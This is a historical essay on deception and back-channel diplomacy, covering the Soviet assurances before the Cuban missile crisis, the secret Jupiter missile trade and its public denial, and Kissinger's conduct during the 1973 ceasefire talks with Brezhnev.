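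John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts. He first raised the possibility of offensive missiles on 10 August and repeated it to the president on 22 and 23 August. He reasoned that the Soviet Union knew it was far behind in nuclear missiles, and that putting medium-range missiles in Cuba would be a quick way to catch up. When a U-2 flight on 29 August found the anti-aircraft sites, he remarked that Moscow was not installing them "to protect the cane cutters". He thought they were there to stop American planes from photographing something else.

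McCone was right, but he was a poor advocate. In the same August discussions he proposed staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro, which made him seem eager for war. He was also a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and he spent most of September on his honeymoon in France, sending warnings by cable. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI* records that on 5 October he told Bundy that medium-range missiles in Cuba were more a "probability" than a "possibility". Bundy doubted that Moscow would dare. Kent later argued that McCone could not have won the argument even if he had been in Washington, because the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union all agreed with Bundy.

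Washington also received true reports about the missiles but dismissed them. Refugees, tourists and foreign diplomats sent so many stories from Cuba, some of them absurd, that analysts stopped taking the sensible ones seriously. Hansen cites a former Cuban intelligence officer who claimed this was partly deliberate. He said the planners leaked accurate details of the deployment through Miami exile groups because they knew the CIA considered those groups unreliable. In late September, Cuban officials also released some 17,000 intercepted letters that mentioned Soviet troops and missiles. This account rests on one interested witness. If it is accurate, Moscow and Havana leaked the truth through people Washington distrusted while using more trusted contacts to deliver their false assurances.

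On this evidence, the assurances were a minor cause of the surprise. They told the president what he already believed, that the arms were there to defend Cuba. Suppose he had put the chance of offensive missiles at 5%. A denial from someone he expected to pass on only 30% of false denials would have lowered his estimate to a little under 2%, too small a change to affect many decisions. Without the assurances, the estimate of 19 September and the limits on the U-2 would probably have been the same. The assurances would have mattered more if the president had been seriously worried and had asked Bolshakov in order to find out.

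### The photographs, and why Kennedy kept quiet

At a meeting chaired by Robert Kennedy on 4 October, McCone presented a map showing how much of Cuba had not been photographed from the air since late August. He objected strongly to the limits on flights, and by his own record the discussion became heated because nobody wanted to admit having imposed them. The president then approved a flight over western Cuba, which took place on 14 October.

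The U-2 flew at 72,500 feet and took 928 photographs, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2017). Specialists at the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington examined the film on 15 October, comparing it with earlier pictures and known Soviet equipment. A U-2 photograph of 29 August in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows no construction at San Cristóbal. The new film showed launchers, missile trailers and special transport trucks, and the specialists identified the weapon as the SS-4, a medium-range ballistic missile. Bundy told the president at 8:45 the next morning.

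To keep the deployment secret, the planners had issued winter clothing to troops bound for the tropics and forbidden their crews to post letters, but Heitchue (2022) notes that they made no attempt to hide the sites from the air. One Soviet official had claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. General Anatoli Gribkov, who worked on the plan, thought that only someone with no military experience could believe this, given how much construction each site needed. CIA analysts concluded that Khrushchev had accepted the chance of discovery and was counting on American acquiescence. The verbal assurances therefore had to be believed only until the work was done, so that he could present Washington with a fait accompli.

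On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House. By his own record, which Hershberg published, the conversation lasted two hours and twenty minutes. He said he had been instructed to repeat that Soviet aid to Cuba "pursues exclusively the object of rendering Cuba assistance to its defensive capacity". He added that Soviet specialists were training Cubans to use some types of defensive arms, and that his government would never have taken part in the aid otherwise. His statement about training was a palter, because he directed attention to weapons that Cubans would use and left out the ballistic missiles, which Soviet crews would operate.

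Gromyko knew about the missiles and later defended himself by saying, correctly according to the record, that Kennedy had never asked him about them outright. But Kennedy did read aloud his public statement of 4 September, in which he had said that there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" in Cuba and that "the gravest issues would arise" if it were otherwise. Had there been no missiles, Gromyko could have confirmed that there were none. Instead, by his own record, he said only that his government's statements, including the one he had just made, had given Washington a clear view of Soviet policy on Cuba. Dobrynin was also in the room and, if his memoirs are accurate, did not know that his minister was concealing anything.

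Kennedy was deceiving Gromyko too. With the photographs in his desk drawer, he told Gromyko that the United States took Soviet statements about the arms "on trust", which was a lie because he knew the statements were false. He had practical reasons for lying. His advisers had not yet chosen between a blockade and an air strike, and on 17 October McNamara and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that warning Moscow would give the crews time to ready the missiles. Kennedy had also restricted the news to about fifteen officials so that neither Congress nor the press could force a hurried decision.

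Kennedy may still have been trying to give Khrushchev a way out. He told Gromyko several times that the United States did not intend to invade Cuba, and offered to give Khrushchev assurances of this if he asked. Gromyko missed the hint and reported to Moscow the next day that the situation was "completely satisfactory". Kennedy got four more days to prepare in secret, and Khrushchev lost his last chance to withdraw the missiles quietly.

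### What "defensive" was supposed to mean

After Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on 22 October, Khrushchev argued that they were defensive because their purpose was to stop an American invasion. He did not admit to having lied. He made this argument in his letters to Kennedy. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (Kornbluh, 2012) describes how he also made it to William Knox, an American businessman visiting Moscow on 24 October.

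The Soviet argument that the missiles in Cuba were defensive had some merit. The United States had backed the landing at the Bay of Pigs, and in 1962 it was running a secret programme to overthrow Castro. A missile that deters an attack on Cuba can be called defensive in the same sense as an American missile in Europe. But on 4 September Kennedy had defined "offensive" and "defensive" by what a weapon could do, and had named ground-to-ground missiles as offensive. Every later Soviet use of "defensive" answered an American question that relied on this definition. Moscow knew the definition and expected Washington to apply it to the Soviet answers.

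The secrecy also weakens the claim that the missiles were meant to defend Cuba, because a weapon cannot deter an invader who does not know about it. At the end of August a Cuban delegation asked Khrushchev to make the deployment public, partly to avoid an American overreaction, but he insisted on keeping it secret. According to the staff study, he mainly wanted to change the nuclear balance between the superpowers, and protecting Cuba was a lesser benefit. That would explain why he needed the missiles in place before Washington could object.

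In his speech on 22 October, Kennedy objected to the manner of the deployment as well as to the weapons, calling the deployment a "sudden, clandestine decision". Khrushchev never conceded that the missiles were offensive. When he agreed on 28 October to dismantle them, he called them the "arms which you described as offensive".

### What the deception cost

Robert Kennedy wrote that when he saw the photographs on 16 October, he realised that the Soviet assurances had been "one gigantic fabric of lies". On the evening of 23 October, he went to see Ambassador Dobrynin. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow conveyed Kennedy's anger and his feeling that Khrushchev had personally betrayed him. The Kennedys had not based their policy on the assurances, but the deception seems to have hurt them because they had treated the private contact as an honest relationship.

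The deception hurt Moscow in the settlement, because Kennedy would not take Khrushchev's word that the missiles were leaving and demanded proof. When Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, the two sides agreed that American warships would come alongside the departing Soviet ships and photograph their cargo. Kennedy also kept reconnaissance planes over the island. The State Department's summary shows that Washington was still prepared to accept a Soviet assurance that there would be no submarine base in Cuba, a promise that American planes and ships had a good chance of checking.

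Bolshakov lost his position. In November the columnist Joseph Alsop described his part in the deception in print, which left him of little use for carrying secret messages. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy in December about the press stories on their confidential contacts. Kennedy replied that he was sorry to see Bolshakov go, which suggests that he did not blame Bolshakov for the message he had carried. Moscow recalled Bolshakov around the end of the year.

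Dobrynin took over carrying private messages between the two leaders. He too had unknowingly given the Kennedys a false assurance, but as an accredited ambassador he could get instructions from Moscow and put American replies on record. Robert Kennedy trusted him with the most sensitive offer of the crisis on 27 October, four days after their angry meeting.

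## American messages and secrecy during and after the missile crisis

In late October 1962, Robert Kennedy reproached Ambassador Dobrynin more than once for the Soviet deception over Cuba. Some American messages that week were also misleading, though not always deliberately. Two journalists passed on a concession that the president had apparently not approved, and a third mistook a KGB officer's lunch conversation for an offer from Moscow. The deliberate deception came afterwards, and it mainly misled people on the American side. President Kennedy kept a private promise to Khrushchev about missiles in Turkey but denied to his allies and the American public that he had made it.

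### The offer of 23 October

The journalists Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett met Bolshakov on 23 October at Robert Kennedy's request. Bartlett was a syndicated columnist and the president's closest friend. By Bolshakov's account, both men raised the idea of trading the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Jupiters were nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, and the agreement to put fifteen of them in Turkey dated from October 1959, according to Chang and Kornbluh (1998). *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) explains that Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, saw the missiles as a symbol of the American commitment to defend them. Any trade would therefore look as if the United States was sacrificing an ally's security for its own.

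The historian Philip Zelikow argues in The American Interest that the president had not authorised the offer, partly because of what Kennedy said the day before. Responding to a suggestion from Rusk about the Jupiters, Kennedy said he would negotiate over them only after the Soviets had agreed to withdraw from Cuba. On the evening of 23 October, Kennedy sent his brother to see Dobrynin, and neither man's account of that meeting mentions the Jupiters. If the president had wanted to propose a trade that day, the meeting would have been the obvious occasion.

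Both journalists had probably got the idea from Robert Kennedy, so the second report did not independently confirm the first. But the offer must have looked well confirmed to Moscow, since it came twice in one day from men close to the Kennedys. Zelikow thinks Khrushchev's public demand of 27 October was probably influenced heavily by Bolshakov's reports and by a Walter Lippmann column suggesting the same trade. Turkey was bound to denounce the demand at once. Washington expected a long argument, during which the missiles in Cuba would become a fait accompli.

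Evan Thomas, whose op-ed Zelikow was answering, instead treated the contacts of 23 October as the first version of the deal that later ended the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes Bartlett as the president's secret emissary to Soviet intelligence, but does not claim that the president approved a Jupiter offer. Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told the Cubans in November that the Soviet leaders "had not thought at all about the bases in Turkey" until they saw Lippmann's column. If that is true, Holeman and Bartlett made no difference. But Castro found the idea of a trade repugnant, so it suited Mikoyan to blame an American columnist. In the same talks, Mikoyan hid from Castro that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters.

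Zelikow's evidence that the message was unauthorised is stronger than his evidence that it influenced Moscow. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, three days after Bolshakov's meetings, did not mention Turkey. If the reports had impressed him, it is odd that he waited another day to ask for the Jupiters' removal, unless the reports were slow to reach him. Either way, there is no sign that anyone in Washington was trying to deceive him. According to Zelikow, the president had always been sympathetic to a trade, so the brothers could easily have misunderstood each other. Moscow could not have known that the message might lack the president's approval.

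### Scali and Feklisov's second meeting

Three days later Washington made a similar mistake about a Soviet messenger. After John Scali had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov on 26 October, Rusk sent Scali back to tell him that the United States saw a basis for agreement. They met at the Statler Hotel at about 7:30 that evening. Scali said he spoke for the highest authority, and Feklisov asked him several times to confirm it. Feklisov then added his own demand that United Nations observers also watch American forces withdraw from the southern United States. Scali had no instructions on that and would not discuss it.

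The two men's reports of this second meeting agree on almost everything except whose proposal they were discussing. Fursenko and Naftali found that Feklisov described it to Moscow as a new American proposal, while Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had welcomed American interest in a Soviet one. Both may have been sincere, because U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, had been suggesting a similar formula since 24 October, and Feklisov had pointed out at lunch that Cuba's delegate had raised one in the Security Council. Feklisov also explained in his cable who Scali was, which would have been unnecessary if Moscow had chosen the journalist as a channel.

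The cable left Washington at about midnight. Feklisov later claimed that he had been waiting for Dobrynin to sign it, and Dobrynin retorted that a KGB cable did not need his signature. On 27 October Scali met Feklisov again and scolded him for Khrushchev's new demand. Feklisov's report of the scolding reached the Soviet Foreign Ministry an hour after Khrushchev publicly accepted the American terms.

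The meetings mattered mainly because they shaped how Washington interpreted Khrushchev. In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev offered to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, and suggested that an American promise not to invade would remove the need for Soviet specialists on the island. He did not explicitly offer to remove the missiles, and Kennedy's advisers took that part from Scali's report. They were lucky that Khrushchev was by then preparing to settle on roughly those terms.

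### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin on 27 October

On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening the president and eight others agreed on a reply to Khrushchev. A formal letter would offer a pledge not to invade Cuba in return for the verified removal of the Soviet missiles. Robert Kennedy would tell Dobrynin in person that time was short and that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. The two met at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m.

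Zelikow considers the warning of an American attack the main point of the conversation. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy recalled demanding a commitment by the next day that the bases would be removed, and saying that the United States would otherwise remove them itself. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, published by the National Security Archive, is gentler and describes Kennedy's call for an answer by the next day as "a request, and not an ultimatum". Kennedy also predicted that the Soviet Union would respond to an American bombing "somewhere in Europe" and that millions would die. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein found this admission strange, because describing the harm to one's own side weakens a threat. They thought he was asking for Soviet help as much as threatening.

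Historians have wondered whether the warning was a bluff. In a meeting he secretly recorded on 29 October, Kennedy told the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps that on Saturday night "we had decided" to begin the air strike on Tuesday. The recording makes it hard to call the warning a lie, although Kennedy may have wanted to sound resolute in front of military men, and nobody can be sure he would have given the order.

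In his memoirs, Khrushchev recalled Robert Kennedy saying that the American military might overthrow the president. But Dobrynin's cable contains only a passing remark that some generals were "itching for a fight" and a warning that the situation might get out of control. Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it. Khrushchev was paraphrasing the cable from memory years later, so forgetfulness would also explain the difference.

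Robert Kennedy did tell Dobrynin one untruth, about how many people knew of the assurance on Turkey. He said that only two or three people in Washington knew besides himself and his brother, and three days later he named just two, Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson. Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew, including the Kennedys. He may have wanted Moscow to think any leak would be easy to trace, or to stress how secret the matter was.

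### Whether it was a trade

The participants' accounts of what Robert Kennedy promised differ. According to Dobrynin's cable, the president was ready to reach agreement on Turkey but needed four to five months to carry it out and could say nothing in public. In *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, Robert Kennedy rules out any exchange but adds that the Jupiters will be gone soon after the crisis. In 1988, Bundy described a private assurance that would lapse if Moscow ever mentioned it. Rusk said he had wanted Dobrynin to receive it "only as information, not a public pledge".

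Two documents from 30 October give contradictory accounts of the same conversation. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the Turkish bases, and that he, Dobrynin, had asked again to make sure. Robert Kennedy's own record, *Memorandum for The Secretary of State* (1962), records Dobrynin as saying that he understood there was no arrangement. Rusk, who received the memorandum, had proposed the assurance himself and already knew what it was, so that statement was probably included for anyone who might read the file later. Dobrynin had some reason to make a concession sound firm, but Sorensen's later testimony supports his account. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal", and that he had removed this when he edited the diary for publication.

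Zelikow still calls the assurance "not quite" a trade, because the Americans refused to negotiate over the Jupiters and said only that the missiles would be leaving. Bernstein called it a "hedged promise" in *The Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey?*, which he wrote from American papers before the Soviet cable was available. The disagreement is partly about wording. In every American version, Kennedy would take the missiles out of Turkey once the crisis was over, and he let Khrushchev know this to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The arrangement was in substance a trade, with secrecy as one of its terms.

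Scholars disagree about whether Kennedy needed to make the Jupiter offer. Zelikow argues that Khrushchev had decided to give in, and had told his colleagues so, before Dobrynin's cable arrived. The cable then made him hurry. Lebow and Stein give the offer more credit and think that a threat alone might have failed. The order of events favours Zelikow, though an offer that arrived late could still have made the retreat easier for Khrushchev to defend.

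Zelikow also classes this meeting as front-channel diplomacy, because the president had discussed the plan with his top advisers and sent Khrushchev a formal letter at the same time. But the meeting was closer to a back channel in its secrecy, since only Rusk, his deputy George Ball and Thompson in the State Department knew about the assurance.

### A promise that Kennedy would not put on paper

Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. On 28 October, the day he publicly agreed to withdraw the missiles, he sent President Kennedy a private letter that linked the Cuban settlement to the bases in Turkey. Dobrynin delivered it on the 29th to Robert Kennedy, who returned it the next day. Robert Kennedy said he did not want to risk handling such a letter, because nobody could know when it might surface, and that it could do "irreparable harm" to his political career.

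Dobrynin protested that Moscow had no intention of publishing the correspondence. Robert Kennedy, by his own account, answered that Dobrynin had also told him the Soviet government never intended to put missiles in Cuba. The September deception had given the Americans a good excuse to refuse a written guarantee, though Kennedy's fear for his career suggests that they would have refused one anyway. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions because he reasoned that refusing would only weaken what Kennedy had just confirmed aloud.

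### What the allies and the public were told

Kennedy began denying the bargain within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. On 28 October he telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Truman that "we rejected" the Soviet demand about Turkey, and told Eisenhower that the United States could not get into such a deal. McNamara and Rusk later assured Congress that there had been no trade. In January 1963 the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara about a possible deal, and both denied it, according to Fanfani's diary.

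American officials paltered in their explanation to the allies. They proposed replacing the Jupiters with submarines carrying Polaris missiles, on the grounds that the Jupiters were obsolete and easy to attack. This was true, but it left out the promise to Khrushchev. Bundy later described the official line as "accurate—if incomplete".

Some of the people who repeated this explanation believed it, just as Dobrynin had believed what he passed on in September. McNamara put the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, in charge of removing the Jupiters and told him not to ask why. In an interview for the Kennedy Library, McNaughton maintained that the operation had nothing to do with the settlement of the missile crisis.

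Moscow knew the truth and helped to hide it, but suspicion still spread. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and reported that "almost everyone" he talked to believed there had been a Soviet-American agreement. Some pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles, which was hard to explain if they were merely old.

The secret damaged the reputation of Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. On 17 October he had advised Kennedy in writing to make clear, before using force, that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Three days later he also suggested giving up the American base at Guantánamo, a broader plan that Kennedy set aside. In December, Bartlett and another friend of the president, Stewart Alsop, published an inside account of the crisis in *The Saturday Evening Post*. It quoted an unnamed official as saying that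 "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that became a byword for appeasing Hitler. According to History News Network, the article was also the source of the popular story that Robert Kennedy had ended the crisis by ignoring Khrushchev's second letter and answering the first. The formal American reply did follow that plan, but the story omitted the private assurance.

Kennedy wrote to Stevenson on 5 December that he regretted the fuss and had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. That was false, as Bartlett recalled showing Kennedy the passage about Stevenson before publication. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) reports that Alsop wrote that Kennedy cut a favourable paragraph and left the Munich line alone. The historian Gregg Herken concluded that Kennedy had written the line himself. Nobody can check this against the draft, because Alsop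 returned the page with Kennedy's handwriting to Kennedy and it was destroyed.

The secret lasted for more than 26 years. *Thirteen Days* gave the first public hint that the Jupiters had come up. In 1970 the former Turkish prime minister İsmet İnönü told parliament that Turkey had learned in 1963 of an American deal with Moscow, but how it learned is still unclear. Khrushchev's memoirs explicitly described an exchange in 1974. American officials fully acknowledged the deal only in 1989, when Dobrynin pressed Sorensen at the Moscow conference.

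Kornbluh argues that the false version taught a generation of policymakers to rely on force instead of negotiation. Such an effect is hard to measure, but when Lyndon Johnson became president in November 1963, nobody had told him about the bargain, even though he had sat with Kennedy's advisers during the crisis.

### Checking one withdrawal and trusting the other

After the September assurances, Kennedy would not take Khrushchev's word that the missiles were leaving Cuba. Castro refused to let inspectors into the country, so American planes photographed the bases and American ships checked the cargo of Soviet vessels at sea. The checks at sea needed the cooperation of the Soviet crews, who had to let the Americans see what they were carrying. The two governments later used similar cooperative measures for the Soviet bombers. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November.

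These checks could show that missiles had left, but not that none remained. On 1 November Rusk wondered aloud whether the promised withdrawal might be "a gigantic hoax". *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007) describes rumours of hidden missiles that lasted for months. On 17 November McCone told Kennedy that at least four kinds of short-range missiles were still in Cuba, some able to carry nuclear warheads. Thousands of Soviet troops also stayed.

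Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, later said that about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons had been in Cuba. He thought that if Washington had known this, doubts about whether all of them had been removed would have seriously plagued the settlement, because their removal would have been very difficult or impossible to verify. Coleman finds, however, that American officials had assumed such warheads might be there. His evidence suggests that Kennedy was more willing than some of his advisers to accept a risk he could not rule out.

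Khrushchev had no arrangement for inspecting the Jupiters and no document to hold Kennedy to his word. Kennedy could not easily keep his promise alone, because Turkey had to agree and he could not tell its government why he was in a hurry. The Turkish military had the final say and was reluctant. To win it over, Washington reversed a planned cut in military aid, sped up the delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to Izmir on 14 April 1963. Dismantling began the next day. On 25 April McNamara told Kennedy that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday". Robert Kennedy had said the removal would take at least four to five months, and it took almost six.

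Moscow could probably follow much of this from outside. The Turkish foreign minister had announced in January that his government accepted the withdrawal. The State Department did not help the press photograph the dismantling, but it advised against hiding missiles as they were moved by road, because too much mystery might attract attention. An oral promise to remove large weapons from known sites is easier to check than a promise that no weapons are hidden on an island.

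The promise also required the United States to give up fairly little. Khrushchev called it "symbolic" because the Jupiters were already obsolete. He had apparently decided to withdraw from Cuba before he heard Kennedy's promise, so his withdrawal does not show that he believed it. The Soviet missiles left months before the American ones, so Moscow carried the risk of a broken promise. If Kennedy had broken it in the spring of 1963, Khrushchev could have exposed the bargain, but he would have had no signed American document to support his claim.

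## Kissinger, Brezhnev and the ceasefire of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and two weeks later Henry Kissinger flew to Moscow to agree a ceasefire with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Their bargain was in writing, unlike Kennedy's secret oral promise about the Jupiters, and the United Nations Security Council adopted it on 22 October as Resolution 338. But before he left Moscow, Kissinger let the Israelis know that they could take longer to stop fighting than the text allowed. Israel's army then surrounded the Egyptian Third Army, Brezhnev threatened to act alone, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert.

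### The channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin

As President Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger had dealt privately since 1969 with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador who had unknowingly passed on false assurances about Cuba in 1962. Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged messages through the two men, bypassing the State Department. Kissinger became secretary of state two weeks before the war. The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* notes that he also remained national security adviser. Few other officials could then compare what he told the Soviets with what he told anyone else.

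Dobrynin (1973), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, describes discussing the war alone with Kissinger over lunch on 12 October. According to Dobrynin, Brezhnev sent word the next day that he was pleased by Nixon's determination to keep improving relations. Dobrynin also recorded that Kissinger telephoned that day and passed on Nixon's regret that the two governments had not found a peaceful solution that gave neither country "unilateral advantages". But on the first day of the war, by Dobrynin's account, Kissinger had claimed that Moscow knew about the attack in advance.

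Moscow kept using the channel partly because it had no better way to influence Israel, with which it had broken off relations in 1967. By 18 October Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were threatening to cut off the Egyptian forces on the east bank, and only Washington could make Israel stop. That evening Dobrynin read Kissinger a draft ceasefire resolution, and the next morning Brezhnev invited Kissinger to Moscow.

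### Moscow, 20 and 21 October

Kissinger wanted a ceasefire, but he meant to delay it so that the Israelis could advance first. Hours before his flight, he told defence and intelligence chiefs that the trip would delay a resolution by a "few days", according to the record of the briefing published in *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003).

Nixon then made stalling harder by writing to Brezhnev that Kissinger had "full authority" to negotiate. Kissinger told Brezhnev on the first evening that he would still want to check any understanding with the president. Nixon also instructed Kissinger to propose that the two superpowers impose a lasting settlement on both sides in the war. Kissinger told his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, that he was shocked, and he ignored the instruction, so Brezhnev never heard the president's proposal from him.

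The two sides drafted the resolution in one meeting on 21 October. The Soviets too kept a secret, taking care not to reveal that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt was "begging" for a ceasefire. Under the agreed terms, the armies would stop in place twelve hours after the Security Council voted. The parties would then negotiate "under appropriate auspices", which Brezhnev took to mean that Moscow and Washington would both take an active part. Kissinger agreed that the Council should vote by midnight. He then cabled John Scali, the American ambassador to the United Nations, to "proceed at a deliberate pace". Scali was the former reporter who had lunched with Feklisov in 1962.

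Kissinger sent another cable that day for Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador in Washington. He wrote that Washington would understand if the Israelis needed "some additional time for military dispositions" and that he could accept their taking "slightly longer" than the twelve hours. Dawn reports his explanation that a four-hour breakdown in communications had kept Israel from learning about the ceasefire plan, and his warning that the message required "total discretion".

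Kissinger was still in Moscow and could have asked Brezhnev for a later start. Instead, he chose to give one side extra time without telling the other. The breakdown was real, and a few extra hours might have seemed fair compensation for the lost notice.

### Tel Aviv, 22 October

The Soviets knew that Kissinger was going on to Israel. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko suggested over breakfast, laughing, that it would be better not to announce the destination from Moscow.

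According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Kissinger told Prime Minister Golda Meir in Tel Aviv, "You won't get violent protests from Washington if something happens during the night". He would be flying at the time. Burr interprets this as leeway to prepare operations before the ceasefire began. But the ceasefire was due at 6:52 that evening, so most of the night Kissinger was talking about came after the deadline. He also told Meir that American strategy was to "keep the Arabs down and the Russians down", which is hard to reconcile with the message about unilateral advantages that he had given Dobrynin nine days earlier.

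At a military briefing later that afternoon, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, said that his forces had not managed to "finish" the Third Army and could do so in "two, maybe three days". Kissinger asked a few questions about details but did not warn against trying. The meeting ended about two hours before the ceasefire was due.

### The ceasefire collapses, 23 and 24 October

It is unclear whether the Egyptians or the Israelis fired first that night. The Israeli army moved large amounts of equipment across the canal and began encircling the Third Army. Meir told the American ambassador the next day that her troops had orders to keep fighting "until and unless the Egyptians stop".

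At 10:40 a.m. in Washington on 23 October, a Soviet diplomat read Kissinger a message in which Brezhnev complained of "flagrant deceit on the part of the Israelis". Brezhnev then wrote to Nixon over the hotline, which neither leader had used since the Middle East war of 1967. He told Nixon that the reasons for Israel's "treachery" were "more obvious to you". The letter arrived at 12:36 p.m., according to a note on *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, and promised to insist that Israel respect it.

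Dinitz's cables home describe what the Americans were telling Israel in the same hours. Jackson and Trachtenberg's *New Israeli Documents on the 1973 War* includes English extracts from several of them. At 12:40 p.m. Scowcroft passed on a request from Kissinger, who was with the president, that Israel cease fire immediately. At about 3 p.m., though, Kissinger kept Dinitz behind for a private talk. The Security Council was about to call on both armies to return to their positions of the previous evening. According to Dinitz, Kissinger said that a withdrawal of 200 or 300 unimportant yards would be enough, and that Israel could then say nobody knew where the line had been. He said the Americans would support this covertly and Scali would speak publicly about the uncertainty. Kissinger added that he had advised Meir to extend Israel's gains before he got back to Washington.

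At 5:15 p.m. the White House sent Brezhnev a message from Kissinger. In it, Kissinger wrote of maintaining "unity" but expressed reservations about the return to earlier positions, saying that the actual positions were in doubt. This was true, but it was also a palter, a true statement used to mislead, because Kissinger had just offered to help Israel exploit that doubt.

That evening, according to Dinitz, Kissinger also pointed out that the 25,000 Egyptians in the Third Army would soon be without water or supplies, which would give Israel the upper hand in any case. He recommended a token withdrawal to buy time. Meir rejected it but pledged that Israel would stop shooting if the Egyptians did.

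Brezhnev complained again on the morning of 24 October, and Nixon replied with Israeli assurances that there had been no advances since 7 a.m. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, wrote that day that the Israelis had "no real interest" in halting. In a telephone call at 3:40 p.m., Kissinger asked Dinitz to assure him that Israel was taking no military action, and told Dinitz that he had instructed Scali to "delay and confuse" the question of a return to the original line. The record of this call is American, so the evidence for Kissinger's private tactics does not depend on Israeli cables alone.

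### Brezhnev's letter and the American alert

At about 10 p.m. on 24 October, Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and dictated a new letter from Brezhnev to Nixon. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

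Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official who later published a memoir, *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War*, called the letter an overreaction. As Burr summarises his account, Brezhnev himself added the sentence about unilateral steps to pressure Washington, and nobody in the Politburo intended to move troops or expected a military response. Sadat had been sending desperate appeals, and slow communications may have left Moscow with outdated information about the battle. By that evening the Americans thought the front was quiet.

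Israelyan's account looks a little too reassuring in light of newer Soviet documents. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, agrees that Moscow was managing the crisis badly and had no plan to undercut the United States. But according to the Daily Alert's summary of his article, Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv. That request was far from an order, though it means that force was under discussion.

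Kissinger and other senior officials met late into the night. They noticed that Soviet transport planes had stopped flying supplies to Egypt and wrongly suspected that Moscow was keeping the planes free to carry troops. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces to DEFCON 3, a raised level of readiness on a scale from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. The officials also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean. The Daily Alert summary attributes the alert to intelligence reports of a Soviet ship carrying nuclear cargo to Alexandria, and both concerns may have played a part.

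Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for a firm reaction, even "the shock of a military alert". But Burr found that Nixon was overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal, did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day and played no part in the discussion. His officials wrote a reply in his name and sent it without his having read it. The reply, which reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., rejected the joint force and denied that anyone was violating the ceasefire "on any significant scale".

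It is unclear whether Kissinger believed the Soviet threat. On the afternoon of 25 October he told a Chinese diplomat that it was a bluff, but he later said that he had not thought so and could not have taken the risk. William Quandt, then on the National Security Council staff, thought it was a bluff and recalled that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

Moscow believed Nixon had staged a crisis for domestic purposes, and did not see the alert as a defensive response to Brezhnev's letter. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) told his government that the White House was diverting attention from Israel's "treacherous behavior", from American indulgence of it and from Watergate. When Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger angrily that morning, Kissinger attributed the alert largely to "domestic considerations". Burr calls this claim misleading.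 It can only have encouraged the Soviet belief.

Dobrynin recommended that Moscow publicly demand an explanation. In the reply that Dobrynin delivered that afternoon, Brezhnev did not mention the alert. He announced that 70 Soviet observers were on their way to Cairo and offered to cooperate with American observers. Brezhnev first mentioned the alert on 26 October, when he wrote over the hotline that it had surprised him and would not intimidate the Soviet Union. He added that he would have "the most serious doubts" about American intentions if Washington did not restrain Israel.

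### Whether Kissinger deceived Brezhnev

People close to Brezhnev later said he had suspected that Kissinger "fooled us and made a deal when he was in Tel Aviv". In Washington, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told colleagues on 25 October that the Soviets might suspect "American duplicity in egging the Israelis on".

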